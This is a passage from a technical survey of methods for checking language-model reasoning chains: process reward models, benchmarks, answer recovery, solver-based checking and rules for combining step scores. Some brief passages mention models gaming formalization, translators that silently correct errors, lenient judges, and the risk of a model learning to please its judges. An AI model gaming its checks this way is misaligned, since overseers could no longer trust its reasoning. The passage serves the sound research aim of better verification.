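| GPRM-14B | Process reward model that writes an analysis | 2026 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 2025 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | Prompted judge | 2024 | 87.9 |

The highest score in the comparison in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is 87.9, by o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The comparison includes no frontier model from 2026, so current judges may score higher. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 5.4 points over "strong baseline models", but GPRM-14B leads GenPRM-7B, a model half its size, by only 1.5 points. GPRM-14B also failed to locate the first error in 38% of the flawed solutions to GSM8K's school math problems, compared with 11% for o1-mini.

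Lee and Hockenmaier tested whether verifiers that judge validity well also judge utility well. They used ProcessBench to measure validity judgments and best-of-N selection to measure utility judgments. In best-of-N selection, the verifier picks one of N chains and scores a point if that chain's answer is right. Across verifiers, the two results were correlated, but imperfectly (R² = 0.69). Among process reward models built from the same base model, those trained on utility labels did markedly worse on ProcessBench than those trained on validity labels.

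The two kinds of label work well together. Lee and Hockenmaier report that training only on examples that scored well on both validity and utility produced a strong process reward model. This filter would remove the false 19.53m, which would fail a validity check no matter how often its continuations reached "California".

More recent work also suggests that the quality of step labels matters. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a process reward model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) had more success without labels. Its trained verifier beat a prompted language-model judge by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench, but these gains don't measure how it compares with a verifier trained on human labels.

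### PRMBench

A verifier's average score can hide the types of error it misses. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) therefore used GPT-4o to insert specific kinds of error into correct solutions from PRM800K, producing 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct, so the full set could contain several hundred faulty cases.

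The measure, PRMScore, combines F1 for detecting wrong steps with F1 for recognising correct ones. The table compares people with the best process reward model in the original study, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, on six of the nine categories.

| What the verifier must handle | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing premises or conditions | 60.3 | 81.6 |
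| Contradictions between steps | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Contradictions of established facts | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Correct but different solutions | 99.4 | 96.2 |

The 99.4 in the bottom row is little evidence of skill, because those solutions contain no errors and a verifier that accepts everything would do well. MetaMath-13B, a weak open model, scored 99.5 there and 49.4 overall. The low score for missing premises matters more, because missing steps were the most common fault ROSCOE's annotators found.

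Overall, people scored 83.8 and the best model in the original study, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, scored 68.8. Zhang and colleagues raised the best result to 74.6 with GPRM-14B, but they didn't test the frontier models of 2026 either. They trained GPRM-14B partly on solutions with deliberately inserted errors, which may help it more on this test than on mistakes that models make on their own.

### Harder proofs and longer chains

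The solutions in ProcessBench come from models that are now old, and most of its problems have a short answer that a verifier might already know. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. More than three quarters of the solutions address open-ended problems, such as proofs. Annotators spent over 500 hours on 1,860 steps, about 16 minutes each, and rejected any step that lacked sufficient justification.

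Verifiers that had done well on ProcessBench did badly here. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score at finding the first error fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7. Stricter marking may explain part of the drop, since a step that is true but poorly justified counts as an error. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing to undergraduate and doctoral proofs, and also assesses the reasons a judge gives for its verdict.

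In long chains, reasoning models often try an idea and then abandon it. A verifier that receives only the steps so far can mistake such a detour for the first error. GPRM therefore also receives the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. It checks whether the current step agrees with earlier steps, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it serves the question, and whether it is correct in itself. In Zhang and colleagues' test, adding the later steps reduced how often the verifier pointed to the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7% of cases.

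In the chain about the greatest common factor, the later steps would show that the model withdrew its first answer of 4. Whether a withdrawn mistake still counts as an error is a matter of convention, and the verifier must follow the same convention as the labels used to test it. A verifier that reads ahead is also harder to use for guiding a model's search, because the search program must first complete every candidate chain.

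Researchers have begun to test verifiers on agents, which act through tools over many steps. On Agent Error Bench, a set of failed agent runs, GPRM-14B found the first faulty step in 54% of cases, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) used step scores to choose among eight attempts at each task in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Filtering the attempts by predicted outcome and then ranking the rest by their step scores worked better than using outcomes alone. At least one of the eight attempts was right on 77.4% of tasks, but no method came close to that accuracy.

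### Leniency, wording and shared mistakes

Weak judges most often err by accepting nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues report the mean M and the harmonic mean H of two rates: the share of correct steps a judge accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects. The two rates are therefore M ± √(M(M − H)), with the higher one for correct steps because these judges err towards acceptance. The last column of the table applies those rates to the benchmark's 1,080 correct and 780 wrong steps.

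| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Share of all steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 93% |

Human annotators accepted 58% of the steps. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the reported share of correct steps would be 93%, and most of the difference would come from the judge. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but showed it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

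Changing the prompt can reverse the ranking of two judges. Pandit and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for the first error directly with one that asked for a verdict on every step, from which they took the first step marked wrong. With the direct prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 57.6 to 52.5. With the step-by-step prompt, Gemini led 62.8 to 53.4. Stronger models tended to gain from the step-by-step prompt, but Seed-OSS-36B lost almost 12 points. He, Zhang and Roth had found GPT-4 robust to the wording of the SocREval prompt, but that result, for one model and one family of prompts, does not carry over to others. Reports of a judge's score should therefore include the exact prompt as well as the model's name.

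A judge can also share the mistakes of the model it is judging. If both learned from the same faulty page that Texas has 39.53m people, the judge will accept step 1. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected fewer wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so some of those errors were probably just hard to spot. A judge from another developer is a sensible precaution, but it may still miss such errors.

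Asking the same judge several times can help less than having it reason for longer. With low reasoning effort, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B scored 59.7 on the step-level task, and a majority vote over as many as 16 such answers barely changed this. A single answer with high reasoning effort scored 70.9. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so several quick readings cannot replace a careful one. A majority vote also cannot remove a mistake that most of the answers share.

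They also found that models labelled steps correctly more often than they had solved them correctly, and took this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low bar, because a judge that accepts every step will match the share of steps solved correctly, and any real ability to spot errors will put it ahead.

### Scoring the structure of a chain

Some researchers train smaller models to judge a chain by how its steps fit together. *LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) turns a long chain into a graph. It splits the chain at words such as "So" and "Wait", then uses an NLI model to compare each new step with short runs of earlier ones. It links the step to up to three places that seem to entail it and up to two that seem to contradict it. A neural network then takes the graph and an embedding of each step as input and predicts whether the final answer is right.

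The network learned from chains with labels for their answers only, so the chain from the opening section that reaches "California" through two errors that cancel out would be a positive example. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, LCoT-GV averaged 77.0% accuracy. It slightly beat LCoT2Tree, an earlier method that builds its structure with a large language model, on the two reasoning models for which the researchers had a comparison (76.6% against 74.7%).

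The links seem to contribute little. When Jaulmes and Alam replaced the embeddings with facts about the graph's shape, such as how many links each step had, average accuracy fell to between 53% and 55%, close to chance. Removing all contradiction links lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points. On MATH, a classifier using only the chain's length did better than LCoT-GV in both available comparisons. The network may therefore rely more on what the steps are about than on whether they follow from one another.

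*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) scores the role of each sentence in an argument. (It is unrelated to *TRACES*, the paper on early stopping.) Six of its eight labels come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A claim rests on data, a warrant explains why the data support it, and backing supports the warrant. A qualifier limits how certain the claim is, and a rebuttal gives exceptions. The other two labels, monitoring and evaluation, come from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people keep track of their own thinking.

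A small classifier gives each sentence i a set of labels lᵢ. A formula then compares this set with a list of allowed combinations:

V = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₛ J(lᵢ, s)

J is the number of labels that the two sets share, divided by the number that appear in either. A plain claim scores 1, while a claim with a qualifier, such as "Texas probably has more people", scores 0.5. A second formula counts good transitions between sentences, such as data to claim, and bad ones, such as monitoring to qualifier:

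C = ½ [(N_good − N_bad)/N_total + 1]

The final score is 0.7V + 0.3C. The Texas chain consists of two pieces of data and two claims, so V = 1. If its one move from data to claim is good and its other two transitions are neutral, C = ½(1/3 + 1) = 0.67 and the chain scores 0.90. The score would be the same if the chain gave the correct figure for Texas, or if step 3 were "Thus California has the longer coastline", because the labels would not change.

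Kim and Yang report a correlation of 0.741 between average TRACE scores and answer accuracy across seven models and 39 benchmarks. Nobody checked whether the steps followed from one another, so this does not test validity. Harder benchmarks may make models both hesitate more and answer wrongly more often, which would produce a correlation even if the score could not detect bad inferences. Within subject areas, right answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher than wrong ones on average. The classifier is weakest on warrants, the label closest to inference, with an F1 of 0.55 against human labels.

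TRACE can still be useful in training. When Kim and Yang added it to a reward for correct answers and length, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.7%. But they acknowledge that fluent reasoning from a false premise gets a high score, as the Texas chain would.

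## Checking the path to the answer by linked facts, answer recovery and formal proof

A chain of reasoning can fail to reach its answer even when every step is good, because a link between two steps is missing. Some programs therefore search for an unbroken route from the question to the answer. Others hide the answer and test whether a second model can recover it, or translate the chain into logic and have a solver check it.

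### Linking facts through shared names

Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, introduce LogicScore, a set of three scores for questions that a reader can answer only by combining several facts. Their example asks who owns the record label of the guitarist who performed on the *Top Gun* theme. Shortened a little, the model's explanation contains five facts:

1. Steve Stevens played guitar on the *Top Gun* theme.
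2. Steve Stevens released an album called *Atomic Playboys*.
3. Warner Bros. Records is in Burbank, California.
4. Warner Bros. Records is a subsidiary of Warner Music Group.
5. James Conkling founded Warner Bros. Records.

The model answers "Warner Music Group", but its explanation doesn't connect Stevens to Warner Bros. Records. Atomic-claim scoring would miss this gap because it checks each fact separately.

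LogicScore looks for the gap by working backwards. A language model splits the explanation into short propositions and identifies the two names in each and the relation between them. The search starts from the dataset's reference answer, not the tested model's answer. Fact 4 mentions Warner Music Group, so the program moves to the other name in it, Warner Bros. Records. Facts 3 and 5 also mention Warner Bros. Records but lead only to Burbank and Conkling, so the search ends without reaching the *Top Gun* theme, the name in the question.

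The three scores are:

- Completeness is 1 if the search finds a path and 0 if not.
- Essentiality is the number of propositions on the path divided by the number of all propositions, and 0 if there is no path.
- Determinateness is 1 if a second model, given only the question and the explanation, produces the same short answer as the first model, and 0 if not.

The *Top Gun* explanation scores 0 for Completeness and therefore 0 for Essentiality. It would probably score 1 for Determinateness, because Warner Music Group is the only owner mentioned. If the explanation also included the fact that Warner Bros. Records released *Atomic Playboys*, the path would use four of the six propositions, and Essentiality would be 0.67. If the added fact were instead that Stevens recorded for Warner Bros. Records, the path would skip the album and use three of the six, so Essentiality would be only 0.5 even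 though the argument is more direct.

Yan and colleagues tested more than 20 models. The table shows some of their results, as percentages, for 1,605 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that each combine several simpler ones. The last column is Essentiality divided by Completeness, which equals the average Essentiality of the explanations that had a path.

| Model | Determinateness | Completeness | Essentiality | Essentiality if a path exists |
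|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 94.10 | 59.21 | 38.98 | 66 |
| o3 | 96.48 | 60.83 | 37.30 | 61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.79 | 60.11 | 27.27 | 45 |
| Claude 4.5 | 89.66 | 63.88 | 27.13 | 42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.03 | 3.82 | 2.37 | 62 |

For Gemini-3-Pro, the second model recovered the answer far more often than the search found a path. A low Essentiality score is hard to interpret alone, as the last column shows. Llama 3.2 1B has by far the lowest score only because its explanations almost never contain a path. When they do, a larger share of their propositions is on that path than in Claude 4.5's explanations, whose low score comes partly from extra material. Yan and colleagues ran each configuration once, so small differences between models mean little.

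An explanation without a complete path to the answer can still contain useful steps. GPT-5-mini rated 76% of the propositions in such explanations by Gemini-3-Pro as relevant progress towards the answer, compared with about 50% for GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5.

The researchers also compared the scores with human judgements on 100 randomly chosen instances. For Completeness, agreement on the Jaccard index, a measure of the overlap between two sets, was 91% on MuSiQue and 98% on a second dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. For Essentiality, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.94. A language model that graded the explanations directly did worse on both measures. People also judged that 94% and 98% of the conversions into propositions were accurate. These results suggest that the program finds paths much as people do, but they do not show that the paths are good arguments.

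The search ignores what the relations mean, so a path of shared names does not prove entailment. Suppose the explanation contained the sentence "Steve Stevens never recorded for Warner Bros. Records." The search would connect the two names and report a complete path, even though the sentence denies the link the answer needs. Yan and colleagues keep the relations in the output so a reader can inspect them, and they warn that Completeness is not a proof of validity. The search also doesn't test whether the propositions are true.

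The Texas chain shows that the method is poorly suited to comparison questions. The reference answer, California, already appears in the question, so the search succeeds as soon as it finds step 2, "California population is 39.24m." Completeness is 1 and Essentiality is 1/4, even though the chain ends with the wrong answer. Determinateness is also 1, because a second model would also recover "Texas". A comparison depends on which number is larger, and a path of names does not represent that. Yan and colleagues avoided the problem by selecting questions that need a sequence of linked facts.

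### Recovering the answer from the chain

Determinateness is one version of answer recovery, in which a second model infers the answer from the chain alone. If the second model cannot recover the answer, the chain probably does not support it. But LogicScore gives the second model the unedited explanation, and most explanations state the answer, so the model can copy it without following the argument.

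Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAD-R1*, use a stricter protocol for models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. A program first deletes any sentence in the reasoning that restates the chosen option. Three judge models from different families then receive the question, the options and the remaining reasoning, but not the image or the model's answer. Hiding the image stops the judges from solving the problem themselves. Each judge names the option that the reasoning supports, or returns "insufficient" if the reasoning is too vague or contradictory to support one option.

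The panel's verdict is the option that at least two judges name. If no option gets two votes, the verdict is "insufficient". The consistency score is the share of chains for which the panel's option matches the model's answer:

Consistency = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(ãᵢ = aᵢ)

Here ãᵢ is the panel's verdict on chain i and aᵢ is the model's own answer. An "insufficient" verdict counts as a failure, so a lucky guess cannot raise the score of vague reasoning.

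In the Texas chain, the filter should delete step 4 and perhaps step 3. The chain would still pass, because the judges would recover "Texas" from the two figures. The test would catch the version that gives the same figures but concludes that California has more people, because the figures support "Texas". Comparing the steps in pairs misses that error. However, the judges would also recover "California" from the version with correct figures and an irrelevant conclusion about the coastline, because they can make a good inference themselves even when the chain doesn't.

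The table gives percentage results for four models on the researchers' own benchmark. MedAD-R1 is the model they trained. The last column gives the percentage of remaining cases, in which the panel settled on an option other than the model's answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Answer recovered | Insufficient | Other option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAD-R1 | 95.12 | 97.26 | 0.08 | 2.66 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 76.76 | 92.22 | 0.37 | 7.41 |
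| MiMo-VL-7B | 56.86 | 94.57 | 0.47 | 4.96 |
| LLaVA-Med | 62.24 | 31.50 | 66.31 | 2.19 |

LLaVA-Med's reasoning rarely supported a different option from the one it chose, and mostly contained too little to support any option. Without the "insufficient" verdict, the reasoning would seem to usually contradict the answers. Judges can also recover an answer that is wrong. They recovered 95% of MiMo-VL-7B's answers, but the model answered only 57% of the questions correctly. In a separate test that included the image, the same judges found the visual evidence in its reasoning sound only half the time.

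Zhang and colleagues found that all three judges gave the same verdict on 85.7% of 1,000 chains. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87. The judges could still be wrong when they agree, since models can share a misreading.

Adding a reward for correct answers during training raised one model's accuracy from 90.9% to 92.8%, but the protocol showed that its consistency fell from 94.4% to 93.7%. With a further reward for reasoning that fits the image and supports the answer, accuracy reached 95.1% and consistency 97.3%. That reward came from a different model than the three judges, so the trained model had not simply learned to produce what those judges score highly.

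### Comparing several chains and their answers

A model can give the same answer in several runs but reach it by routes that cannot all be right. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, describe a question asking where a multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four answers were New York, but the reasoning chains behind those three identified the company as Smith & Nance, Ogilvy and Smith Barney. A vote on the answers would miss this disagreement.

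Their method, RACE, takes a model's main output and samples five more. A small model trained for the task shortens each chain to the steps that lead to its answer. RACE then adds up four numbers, each of which should be higher when the main answer is wrong:

- **Disagreement between chains** is the average probability that a sampled chain contradicts a step of the main chain. Steps that matter more to the answer get more weight.
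- **Spread of answers** is the entropy of the sampled answers after grouping by meaning. It is low when most answers fall into one close group.
- **Fit between chain and answers** is a language model's average uncertainty about each word of the sampled answers when it has the main chain as context.
- **Discarded material** is the share of named entities in the original reasoning that do not appear in the shortened chain.

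In symbols, the first of these is

S = Σⱼ wⱼ (1/N) Σᵢ p_contr(cⱼ, Cᵢ)

where cⱼ is step j of the main chain, wⱼ is its weight and Cᵢ is one of the N sampled chains. Suppose the Texas chain is the main chain, and three of the five sampled chains give the correct 29.53m and conclude "California". With equal weights and a perfect NLI model, each of steps 1, 3 and 4 has a disagreement of 3/5 and step 2 has none, so S is 0.45. If all five samples repeat 39.53m, S is 0 and the false figure goes unnoticed.

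Wang and colleagues tested RACE on seven reasoning models and four question-answering datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, where 50% is chance. RACE beat every earlier method they tested in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a few points. For example, with QwQ-32B on HotpotQA, RACE scored 81.0% and SINdex, which looks only at the answers, scored 78.2%.

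Most of the extra information came from disagreement between chains, which alone scored 75% to 80% on HotpotQA for the five models tested. Discarded material alone scored only 51% to 57%. Shortening the chains also mattered a great deal, raising the score for disagreement from 61.2% to 75.0% for one 7-billion-parameter model.

These figures measure how well RACE predicts a wrong answer. A language model labelled each main answer by comparing it with the reference answer, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning counted as free of hallucination. The results therefore support using RACE to decide which answers to distrust, but provide little evidence about whether a particular reasoning chain is sound.

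### Translating a chain into logic

Formal checking uses calculation instead of a model's judgment to test whether a reasoning step follows from its premises. A language model first translates each step into a formula. A program called a solver then determines whether the premises and the negation of the step can all be true together. If they cannot, the premises entail the step.

For the Texas chain, let p(T) and p(C) be the two populations in millions and let a be the answer. The question becomes two rules: if p(T) > p(C), then a = T, and if p(C) > p(T), then a = C.

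| Step | Formula | Premises | Could the premises be true and the step false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p(T) = 39.53 | The question | Yes |
| 2 | p(C) = 39.24 | The question | Yes |
| 3 | p(T) > p(C) | Steps 1 and 2 | No |
| 4 | a = T | Step 3 and the question | No |

The solver proves both inferences. For step 3, it assumes that p(T) = 39.53, that p(C) = 39.24 and that p(T) is not greater than p(C). The third assumption requires 39.53 to be no greater than 39.24, which is impossible. If someone corrects the first figure to 29.53 but leaves step 3 unchanged, the solver finds that the two figures contradict step 3. It uses both figures at once, so it avoids the errors of pairwise comparison.

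Neither of the two figures follows from the question. A program can mark them as unproved or accept them as premises, but the solver cannot determine whether they are true. If the program accepts them, all four steps pass.

### Systems that use a solver

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) handles unproved steps by asking a language model for the missing premise. In the paper's example, a chain about a benefits claim states that Charlie was born in 2005 and is at most 18 in 2023. The second statement does not follow from the first by logic alone, so the model supplies the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. VeriCoT labels a failed step "untranslatable", "contradiction" or, if it finds no premises that would support the step, "ungrounded".

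This makes hidden assumptions visible, but the model can supply a false one. For step 1 of the Texas chain, it could give "Texas has 39.53m people" as the premise, which trivially entails the step. Feng and colleagues therefore add a language-model judge that checks each premise against the source or against common sense. On questions about tax law, the judge rated 93.5% of the premises taken from the source as grounded in it, and 83.9% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. The judge may make the same mistakes as the model it checks.

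The table gives VeriCoT's results, in per cent, on artificial logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). A chain passes only if every step does. The last column is calculated from the reported figures.

| Dataset | Chains that pass | Right answers, all chains | Right answers, passing chains | Right answers, failing chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |
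| BioASQ | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |

On the puzzles, a pass is a strong sign that the answer is right. On the biomedical questions, the answer is about as likely to be right whether the chain passes or fails, and most chains that fail still have the right answer. Without the step that supplies missing premises, at most 3.3% of chains pass on any of the three datasets, which shows how much ordinary reasoning leaves unstated.

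*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs a solver while a model is still reasoning. The model must write each step as premises, background assumptions and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas, which the solver Z3 tests. If a step scores too low, the model receives the reason and tries again. The table gives averages over eight datasets, in per cent, with and without LogicTrack.

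| Model | Unverified steps, ordinary | Unverified steps, LogicTrack | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LogicTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 62.7 | 54.8 | 81.0 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.3 | 19.0 | 70.7 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.3 | 25.7 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7 | 18.7 | 55.1 | 56.8 |

The share of unverified steps includes bad inferences, but also steps that the program could not translate or the solver could not decide, so it is not an error rate. The most accurate model in the table also had the most unverified steps. In one extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B answered a set of science questions without writing any steps, and its unverified share was 100% although 88% of its answers were right.

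The unverified share also falls partly because the method rejects steps until they pass. Accuracy can improve even when this share rises. In a separate test on SARA, Llama 3.1 8B received feedback only on whether its premises were acceptable, and its accuracy rose by 11 points while its unverified share grew from 39% to 49%. Hu and colleagues report no human check of GPT-4o-mini's translations, so we don't know how many steps passed or failed because of a mistranslation.

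*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) compared a solver's verdicts with human labels on 240 chains from REVEAL. A language model translated each chain into a Python program for Z3 and could add common knowledge that the chain left unstated. The table gives the share of translations that ran, the accuracy on those, and the accuracy on all chains when translations that didn't run count as wrong. The last column gives the same model's accuracy when asked directly whether the logic was correct. The questions came from the StrategyQA and MuSiQue datasets.

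| Questions and translator | Ran | Accuracy if it ran | Overall accuracy | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 71.7 | 82.6 | 59.2 | 79.2 |
| StrategyQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.5 | 82.8 | 68.3 | 75.8 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-4o | 80.8 | 91.8 | 74.2 | 55.0 |
| MuSiQue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.5 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 64.2 |

The solver helped on MuSiQue, where the chains contain concrete facts about people and places. It did worse overall on StrategyQA, where the wording is looser and many translations failed. One chain contained the phrase "longer than every number discovered in Pi", which has no single obvious translation. Both translators date from 2024, and newer models would probably produce more programs that run.

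Leaving out common knowledge also lowered accuracy on the StrategyQA translations that ran, to 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude. Pei and colleagues attribute the gains over direct judging to correct chains that the models had wrongly rejected. The gains are therefore not evidence that a solver catches more bad inferences, which are the minority in REVEAL.

### When the translation is wrong

A solver checks formulas, so its verdict applies to the text only as far as the formulas match it. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) points out that this match is hard to verify independently, because formal systems guarantee only that the proof is valid. Faulty translations into formulas caused some of the failures that Ansari and Liza found in human-written solutions.

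*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a translation can go wrong. In error induction, a valid step becomes a false formal statement. This would happen to step 3 of the Texas chain if the translator wrote the population of Texas as 39.53 and that of California as 39,240,000. In silent correction, an invalid step becomes a true statement. If a chain gave the original figures but concluded that California has more people, a translator might correct the conclusion, and the solver would approve the step because the mistake had been removed. In semantic drift, the formal statement has the right truth value but a different meaning from the original step.

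Silent correction is the most dangerous of these for anyone checking a chain, because it hides exactly the errors that the check should find. To measure it, Cornish and colleagues took mathematical steps that people had marked correct and altered them to make them invalid. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, a language for formal proofs, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each result. The overall measure is

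U = ½E + ½S + F

where E is the share of correct steps whose translation the prover refutes, S is the share of altered steps whose translation it proves, and F is the share of all inputs for which the system produced no usable translation. U is a lower bound on the rate of unfaithful translation, because the prover can fail to find a proof and because it cannot detect semantic drift. A system that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would have a perfect U of 0.

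All four systems trained specifically for translation often corrected errors silently, and those that translated correct steps best were the most likely to do it. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, silently corrected errors much less often.

In one silent correction that was especially hard to spot, a system called Kimina translated the x in a step's equation, 3ˣ = 5, as a whole number instead of a real number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the premises became contradictory, and contradictory premises entail any conclusion. The prover therefore proved the altered, invalid step. LogicTrack and FoVer guard against this by testing whether the premises can all be true before they test the conclusion, but that test would not catch a translator that only changed a number.

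### Writing the proof in a proof assistant

A model can write its proof directly in a proof assistant such as Lean, so its steps don't need to be translated. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks every inference. Only the theorem and its definitions must still match the original question in ordinary language, and checking that is far easier for a person than comparing a hundred translated steps with the sentences they came from.

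Checking a translated step in Lean is a weaker test of the original reasoning. The translator writes only a statement, and a separate prover looks for any proof of it. If a step reaches a true conclusion by a bad argument, the prover may find a good argument and the step will pass.

Even a proof written directly in Lean depends on its assumptions. Lean's kernel would accept a proof that Texas has more people than California if the theorem assumed populations of 39.53m for Texas and 39.24m for California. This is seldom a weakness in pure mathematics, where the assumptions usually define the problem. For a theorem about real states, someone has to check the figures against a source, because the kernel has no access to one.

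## Combining step scores into a score for the chain

Most of the methods described so far score each step. To rank chains or reject bad ones, a program has to combine those scores into one number, and the rule it uses can change the result. Suppose the four steps of the Texas chain score 0.03, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98. The first two scores measure agreement with an accurate source, and the last two measure whether the step follows. The minimum is 0.03, the mean is 0.74 and the product is about 0.028. With a pass mark of 0.5, the chain passes on the mean but fails on the minimum and the product.

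The table adds three invented chains and a fourth rule, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores.

| Step scores | Minimum | Mean | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 (the Texas chain) | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.028 |
| Four steps at 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| One step at 0.03, nineteen at 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.020 |
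| Twenty steps at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The mean is the same for the top two chains, although one contains a false step and the other only mildly doubtful ones. In a chain of twenty steps, a single false one barely lowers the mean. The geometric mean falls more, but this effect also shrinks as the chain gets longer. The product stays low after one bad step at any length, but it also penalises length. Twenty steps at 0.98 get 0.67, less than the 0.72 for four steps at 0.92.

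If each score is an accurate probability that its step is correct, and errors in different steps are independent, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole chain is correct. Without independence, that probability can lie anywhere from 1 minus the sum of the steps' error probabilities up to the minimum score. For twenty steps scored at 0.98, the range is 0.60 to 0.98. The minimum is therefore the most optimistic figure that the step scores allow, although it has a reputation for strictness.

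### The weakest link

The case for using the minimum step score is that a chain of reasoning depends on every step, so one faulty step invalidates the whole chain. Prasad and colleagues use the minimum for this reason. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules for choosing among several solutions to a mathematics problem. The mean performed slightly better than the minimum, but the paper adopted the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof.

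Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, built the principle into the training of a process reward model. Their model learns only from whether each final answer was right, and it has to work out which step was to blame. It estimates the probability pₜ that the first t steps contain an error. When they trained it on the highest of these probabilities alone, it soon gave meaningful values only at the end of the chain, where the answer is. They therefore used a weighted sum:

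P = Σₜ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

As α approaches 0, P approaches the highest error probability, and as α grows, P approaches the mean. With error probabilities of 0.97, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, chosen to match the scores of the Texas chain, P is 0.97 when α = 0.1 and 0.46 when α = 1. The mean is 0.26.

That example treats each number as the score for a separate step. A model that scored the whole chain up to each step would assign a high probability of error at every step, because step 1 of the Texas chain would always be included. The mean and the minimum would then be nearly equal. Anyone choosing a rule therefore has to know whether a score refers to one step or to everything up to that step.

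The weakest-link argument assumes that the answer depends on every step. One of two common exceptions is an irrelevant step. If a chain with correct population figures also says that Texas joined the United States in 1854, the date is wrong, but the answer doesn't depend on it. Taking the minimum step score would still fail the chain. Lee and colleagues found that about four in five wrong steps in long chains had no connection to the final answer.

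The other exception is a conclusion with two separate lines of support. Suppose a chain concludes that California has more people than Texas because California has 39.24m and Texas 19.53m. It then gives a second argument, that California has 52 seats in the House of Representatives and Texas 38, and that seats are allocated by population. The false figure for Texas undermines only the first argument. A fairer rule would take the minimum score within each line of argument and then the maximum across the lines. If the weakest step of the second line scores 0.95, the chain also scores 0.95. This rule requires labels showing which steps support which, and models still label those links imperfectly. The plain minimum remains the right choice for a reader who wants every statement to be true, as in a textbook solution.

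### Matching the rule to the kind of score

The best rule also depends on whether a process reward model was trained on validity labels or utility labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that only validity scores should go into a product or a minimum. Suppose a hard problem has a correct four-step solution, and attempts to continue from each of the first three steps succeed half the time. The utility scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their product, 0.125, counts the same difficulty three times, while the last score already takes account of all the earlier steps. In the paper's tests, the last score worked better than the product or the minimum for models trained on such success rates, but worse for models trained on human or language-model judgments of correctness.

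Taking the lowest step score as the chain's score can also mean scoring the answer instead of the reasoning. For four of the process reward models tested in the same paper, the lowest score fell on the final step, which states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. In those solutions the minimum is the score of the answer step, though a user would believe that it measured the reasoning.

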